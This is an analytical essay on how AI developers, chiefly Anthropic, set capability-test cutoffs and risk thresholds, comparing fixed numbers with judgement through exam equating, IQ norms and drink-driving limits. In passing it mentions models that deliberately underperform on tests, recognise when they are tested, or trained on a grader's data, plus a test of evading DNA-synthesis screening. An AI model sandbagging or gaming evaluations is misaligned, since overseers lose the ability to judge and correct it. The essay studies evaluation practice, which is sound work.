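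Some of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills still separated models in April, but others had stopped. The table gives results with the standard scaffold:

| Task | Cutoff | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a four-legged robot | above 12 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Speeding up a kernel | 300-fold | 252-fold | 190-fold | 399-fold |
| Forecasting error | below 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
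| Writing a compiler | 90% | 69% | 66% | 77% |

All three models pass the robot cutoff, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The kernel and forecasting cutoffs separate Mythos Preview from the other two, and no model reaches the compiler cutoff. Even so, Anthropic no longer relied on the suite in April and had stopped running it by September.

Anthropic's reason is that it had used the suite to check for skills a model would probably need before it could speed up AI research. A model that failed the tasks was unlikely to be dangerous in this way, but a model that passed might still lack other things that research requires. Once models pass such a test, their scores can't show whether the danger is there.

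In virology, too, models have passed the cutoff. Anthropic treats a score of 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test, the average for human experts, as notable. Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, Mythos Preview 0.574 and Mythos 5.1 0.58. Anthropic also changed how it runs the test so that newer models could think before they answered. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 in the old version and 0.59 in the new one, while Opus 5 scored 0.59 in the old version and 0.55 in the new one. A cutoff of 0.57 would therefore flag only Opus 5 in the old version and only Mythos 5 in the new one. Anthropic reasonably doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but then a cutoff in that range wouldn't be meaningful either.

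Sometimes the cutoff itself changes. One test measures whether models can design DNA fragments that get past gene synthesis companies' screening. The April card set the "high concern" cutoff at evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. The September card required the model to meet all the grading criteria for all ten pathogens on all methods. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that a passing design would work in reality.

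A model can also reach a cutoff without anyone drawing the conclusion the cutoff was meant to support. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets are simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but the targets were already simulated before any model scored that high. A developer who objects to them only after a model reaches the cutoff has in effect moved it.

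Models still fall short of the best possible scores on harder tests. In a trial with Mythos Preview, biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked it for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. Anthropic's cutoff was an average below 1.8 errors, and the group with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, worse than the 5.6 for the group with the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the comparison between models partly reflects a change in the trial.

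In CoBench, Anthropic's internal test, a model sees the company's code and messages as they were on a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 falls short. It also scores slightly below Opus 5, although staff find it somewhat more useful. It may score lower because it runs shorter investigations on the same token budget.

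### How examination boards keep a cutoff in place

Examination boards write new questions every year and can't make each edition exactly as hard as the last. They correct for this with equating, a statistical adjustment that finds which score on the new edition corresponds to a given score on the old one. A common method is to put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both editions.

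Suppose two editions of a hacking test each have 40 scored challenges, plus the same ten anchor challenges that don't count towards the score. One group of models took the old edition, and a newer group took the new one:

| | Old edition, older models | New edition, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor challenges solved, of 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Scored challenges solved, of 40 | 20 | 24 |

The newer models solved 70% of the anchors, compared with 50% for the older ones. If the anchors are representative of the old edition, the newer models would have solved 70% of that too, or 28 challenges. They solved only 24 on the new edition, so the new edition is four challenges harder, and the old cutoff of 30 is equivalent to 26 on it. A developer who kept the cutoff at 30 would have unintentionally made the rule more lenient.

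The method works only if the anchors stay secret. Suppose one solution had leaked, and without the leak the newer models would have solved only six anchors. Their expected score on the old edition would then be 24, the same as on the new one, and the cutoff should have stayed at 30. The leak lowered it by four challenges, which makes the rule too strict. If the newer models instead refused one anchor that they could solve, the cutoff would be too high, and some dangerous models could pass.

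Exam boards also have far more test-takers. If results vary by chance around the averages above, the standard error of the new cutoff is about 3.4 challenges with eight models per edition, compared with about 0.2 with 2,000 people. Running each model many times removes some of this error, but not the part that arises because some challenges happen to suit particular models.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has a similar weakness. It links Anthropic's scores to those of other companies' models through a small number of shared tests and models, and Anthropic warns that the results are not directly comparable with Epoch's own. Anthropic also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, which slightly changes older scores, so a cutoff on the index would have to change too to keep the same meaning.

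Unlike exam boards, AI testers can keep an old test-taker unchanged and give it the new edition. If the same eight models took both editions, the standard error in the example would fall to about 1.6 challenges, and no anchors would be needed. This requires developers to keep old models available with their original tools and settings. It also works poorly when the new edition is much harder. If the old models solve none of the new challenges, testers can't use their results to tell which new score corresponds to 30 on the old edition.

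### When new models solve tasks differently

Equating assumes that a task's difficulty relative to other tasks is the same for everyone, which psychometricians call measurement invariance. They check it by comparing people from different groups who have the same overall ability. If 70% of one group solves a question but only 30% of the other does, the question probably measures something besides that ability, and test-makers may remove it.

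AI testers could run the same check on older and newer models, but early results are discouraging. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. Some of these reversals could be due to chance. But if most are real, the choice of anchor tasks could determine how much better the newer models appear, and therefore where the equated cutoff falls.

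Removing or replacing some of a test's tasks can also change how a model does on the rest. In one of Anthropic's tests, models received a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and had to turn one into a working attack. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone.

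Invariance checks only find tasks that have become unusually easy or hard compared with the rest. If a new tool makes every task easier in the same proportion, the checks can't distinguish its effect from a general rise in ability. Testers would have to read the models' working to tell the difference, as Anthropic did when it found that Mythos Preview had trained on the grader's data.

### The Flynn effect and new norms

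IQ scores have also drifted. The political scientist James Flynn compared the results of people who had taken both an old and a new IQ test, and found that they usually scored higher on the old one. Each test is scored so that the average is 100 for people at the time, so higher scores on the old test meant that performance had improved since it was made. Average American scores rose by nearly 14 points from 1932 to 1978, or about 0.3 points a year.

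The gains were much larger in abstract reasoning than in vocabulary or arithmetic, so psychologists still debate how far intelligence itself rose. Regardless, at 0.3 points a year, someone who scores 73 on a test with norms from 15 years ago would score about 68.5 on a test with new norms. The age of the test therefore determines whether that person falls above or below a cutoff of 70. In death-penalty cases, American courts have disagreed over whether to correct scores for this.

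Publishers of IQ tests deal with the drift by renorming, which means giving the test to a new sample of the population and setting its average back to 100. This makes sense for IQ because the score compares a person with other people of the same age. It would be a mistake for dangerous capabilities, because the damage a model can do to a computer network doesn't depend on how it ranks among that year's models. If a developer defined its cutoff as "more capable than 90% of this year's models", a tenth of the models would be above it every year, regardless of how many were dangerous.

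## The case for fixed cutoffs and the case for judgement

Someone can accept all of these weaknesses in test scores and still want developers to commit to a cutoff in advance, because the alternative is to let a company decide, after seeing the results, whether its own product is safe enough to sell.

### What a binding number offers

Developers tend to get test results when they are least able to be impartial. They have already paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release a similar model. If a developer set a cutoff of 30 solved challenges a year ago and its model now solves 31, the developer has to delay the release or publicly break its own rule. Without a cutoff, staff can look for reasons why 31 isn't worrying, and the bad reasons will be harder to spot because others will be good.

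xAI's first thresholds disappeared around the time they would have mattered. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, and a draft doesn't bind anyone. But if the thresholds had been binding, the company would at least have had to explain itself.

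Anthropic's experience suggests that commitments made in advance can work. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it said the old version had led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content, because it needed them to meet its own standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. This is Anthropic's own account. Because most of the policy's thresholds were written in words, it is better evidence for committing early than for using numbers.

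Fixed cutoffs matter more to outsiders than to the company, because anyone with access to a model can rerun a published test and see whether the score is above the cutoff. Outsiders can't check in the same way whether a model gives "meaningful uplift", since that depends on what the company considers meaningful. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A published cutoff would make some violations obvious.

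Competing companies can also adopt the same numerical cutoff, which is part of the appeal of OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on perplexity. If two companies are each willing to wait if the other does, each needs to see whether the other has reached the agreed cutoff. Anthropic currently promises to match its competitors' risk reduction if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, but it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they can.

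### What drink-driving limits have behind them

A legal limit can be useful even if danger doesn't jump at that point. In most American states it is illegal to drive with a blood-alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more. In the late 1990s, a team led by Richard Blomberg studied crashes in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. A week after each crash, the researchers went back to the same place at the same time of day and tested passing drivers who had not crashed. By comparing the two groups, they estimated how alcohol changes the risk of a crash:

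| Blood-alcohol concentration | Crash risk compared with a sober driver |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4 times |
| 0.08% | 2.7 times |
| 0.10% | 4.8 times |
| 0.15% | 22 times |

Crash risk rises steadily through the legal blood alcohol limit of 0.08%, so a driver at 0.079% is practically as dangerous as one at 0.081%. The limit still helps because drivers know the rule beforehand, police everywhere can apply it with the same kind of instrument, and courts don't have to decide in each case how drunk is too drunk.

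Legislators can look at the same curve and choose different limits. Utah lowered its blood-alcohol limit for drivers to 0.05% at the end of 2018. Between 2016 and 2019, its rate of fatal crashes fell by about 20%, compared with about 6% in the rest of the country. One state's results could have other causes, but a legislature can use such evidence to judge whether it set the right limit.

AI developers have no such curve, because nobody has records of how often attackers succeeded or failed with models of different scores. Blomberg's team had data on thousands of drivers, including many who did not crash. Alcohol concentration is also a physical quantity with a true zero, and technicians can check a breath tester against a sample of known strength. Because alcohol impairs driving directly, researchers can give volunteers measured doses and watch them drive in a simulator. A Cybench score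 is only a sign of what a model could do in a real attack. An alcohol concentration of 0.08% affects drivers much as it did in the 1990s, but a Cybench score of 30 can mean something different as soon as someone writes a better scaffold.

A supporter of AI cutoffs might answer that alcohol limits came before most of this evidence. Indiana's 1939 law set the limit at 0.15%, and American states later moved to 0.10% and then 0.08%. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a rough number and revising it. But 0.15% was very lenient, at about 22 times the normal crash risk. It took decades of crashes to correct, and nobody could correct a cutoff for engineered epidemics that way.

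In most states, prosecutors can still charge a driver whose blood alcohol is below the legal limit if other evidence shows that alcohol impaired the driver. A developer could similarly require safeguards whenever a model scores above the cutoff, but not treat a score below it as enough by itself to justify a release.

### Why a number can be worse than judgement

A company that promises to release any model scoring below 50% on a virology test could release one that fails the test but is excellent at designing biological sequences, then defend the release by saying it had followed its rule. Claude Opus 4 was nearly such a case, since its uplift was below Anthropic's cutoff and it got stronger safeguards only because the company considered more than that number.

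Test results often don't clearly show whether the risk is high or low. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A fixed cutoff would have turned the same evidence into a yes or a no without making it more informative.

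Fixed rules can also take time away from better tests. In a review of its first year under the original policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, so the company switched to six months. The original policy also automatically required stronger safeguards if a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. By October 2024 Anthropic no longer thought that this ability, at the level first set, required them, and it kept the level as a checkpoint that prompted more evaluation.

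The consequences attached to a threshold can also distort the measurement. GovAI reports that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A numerical cutoff would have the same problem if the company ran the test itself, since weak elicitation would save it a lot of money. The problem would be smaller if outsiders ran the test.

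However, pressure can influence judgement. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

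Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the survey asked the wrong question, because employees only had to say whether the replacement was more than 50% likely. If all 16 had thought it was 40% likely, the result would still have been 0 of 16, even though none of them had ruled it out. He also asked how many employees would have had to say yes to change the decision. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it had. A better test might not have existed in time, but the company could have decided before the survey what probability to ask about and how many yes answers would change its decision.

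### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

Two weeks after ruling that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer had that threshold. The company had previously committed that, once a model crossed the threshold, it would write an affirmative case showing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. According to GovAI, version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and recommended that the industry as a whole make a "strong argument" for safety.

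The whole rewrite separates what Anthropic promises from what it recommends. The company promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, while security good enough to stop states from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also removed the language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not "hard commitments".

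One reason Anthropic gave was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for more capable models, and that its ambiguous test results made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. In the current version, Anthropic acknowledges that one drawback of asking for strong arguments instead of specific tests is that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument good enough.

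The policy has changed four more times since February:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Makes clear that "doubling" refers to the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
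| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the threshold for automated research and requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report |

Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but this doesn't meet the threshold in version 3.4 because the overall pace hasn't increased. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and in this case progress might just continue at the same rate. This reading is defensible, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But it revised the threshold three times in less than five months while its models were getting closer to it, and a threshold that a developer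 can revise this way doesn't constrain it very tightly.

GovAI was most concerned about the loss of the pause commitment, which it thought made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, but admitting to high risk in a report is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

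GovAI came to view the rewrite more favourably after closer study. The old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones, and the rewrite didn't weaken any protection already in place. GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it also implies that the earlier promise was less binding than many believed.

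When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, its new policy called for more security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and further reports, but not a pause. Zinner notes that the announcement doesn't say which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders couldn't check it. But on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Judgement can therefore lead to a pause too, but outsiders could not have used the policy to predict this one because it sets no score at which a pause has to begin or end.

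### What twelve companies have committed to

Stelling and colleagues examined how much outsiders can predict from twelve companies' frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

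The frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found that this makes it difficult to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for numerical danger thresholds. None scored above 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

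OpenAI had one of the few numerical thresholds, for models that could produce an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Time is easy to measure, but someone still has to judge whether a later improvement is as large as the one from o1 to o3.

The study scored documents, so a company with careful staff but a vague framework would do badly, and a company could get credit for a threshold set far too high. It also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so it doesn't show whether the 2026 rewrite made the policy better or worse.

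Like averages of AI test results, the overall scores depend on the numbers assigned to each level. Each criterion could be scored only 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that scores 0% and 50% on two equally weighted criteria averages 25%, while one that scores 10% and 25% averages 17.5%. If the seven levels were numbered from 0 to 6, both companies would average 1.5. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 34% to 33%, therefore means very little. The finding about vague wording doesn't depend on the averages, and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

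### Four ways to use a score

A developer doesn't have to choose between obeying a number and ignoring it. These four rules ask quite different things of a test:

| Rule | What the score has to do |
|---|---|
| A cutoff blocks release | Rank models correctly and mark a justified level of danger, with little error, for as long as the rule lasts |
| A cutoff triggers more testing or safeguards | Rarely miss a dangerous model |
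| The developer combines several indicators | Add information that the other indicators lack, and share a common unit with them if the developer takes an average |
| Outsiders review a safety case | Support one stated claim in a larger argument |

A cutoff that blocks release needs the best evidence because wrongly blocking a model and wrongly releasing one are both expensive. Suppose blocking a safe model costs $50 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $950 million. The developer should then block a model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. Now suppose reaching the cutoff only triggers further tests, which cost $0.5 million and would reveal any danger. The tests are worth running if the probability exceeds about 0.05%. The developer can therefore set the trigger at a much lower score, without knowing exactly where danger begins. However, further tests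 may not reveal the danger, and somebody still has to decide what to do after them.

A 2026 proposal would add several triggers of this kind, called intermediate warning levels, below the highest thresholds for biological weapons. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people design, build and release a new weapon. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold, but only one missing or doubtful step to conclude that it hasn't. This makes even honest developers more likely to conclude that the threshold hasn't been crossed. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons and added protections anyway, but at its own discretion.

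The proposal would keep the highest thresholds as red lines and tie the warning levels to things a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a step with the model's help or how much they correct its work. Suppose teams need 40 hours for a step without the model and 15 hours with it. If the developer had set a warning level at half the usual time, it would have to add safeguards or justify not doing so. However, the proposal doesn't specify the levels, and the developer would still need evidence that this step holds attackers back.

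**Combining indicators.** Using several tests makes a developer less dependent on any one of them, but a lot depends on how it combines them. Suppose that each of five independent tests flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones:

| The developer restricts a model if | Dangerous models restricted | Safe models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test flags it | more than 99.9% | 23% |
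| At least three tests flag it | 99% | 0.1% |
| All five tests flag it | 59% | almost none |

The middle rule looks excellent only if the tests are independent. If a model refuses dangerous requests or deliberately underperforms, it will probably do so on all five. In the worst case, the tests always agree, and five are no better than one. If the developer doesn't fix a rule for combining results, outsiders also can't tell which results would have changed its decision.

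Each score has to prove the least in a safety case, because the case states what the score is supposed to show. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has this kind of structure. It argues for eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered the threats well enough. Someone who distrusts a test of covert capabilities can see which claim that test affects. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

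The quality of a safety case depends on who checks it, and outside reviewers have already found problems. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published an updated review in May and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

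METR had a more mixed view of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, while the public version put it below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

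In this case the threshold and the review complemented each other. The threshold of 2 gave METR something definite to check, and access to the private report let METR see how close the company was to it. The threshold alone could not have settled the question. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but according to Brinsa, other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

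Outside review still depends heavily on the company's cooperation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Anthropic did use its right to redact in METR's separate assessment of acceleration. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time, but had not done so for the August report, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

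Anthropic's chief executive has proposed making parts of this system compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. But under its current policy, a reviewer who finds the company's argument inadequate can publish that opinion but can't stop a release.
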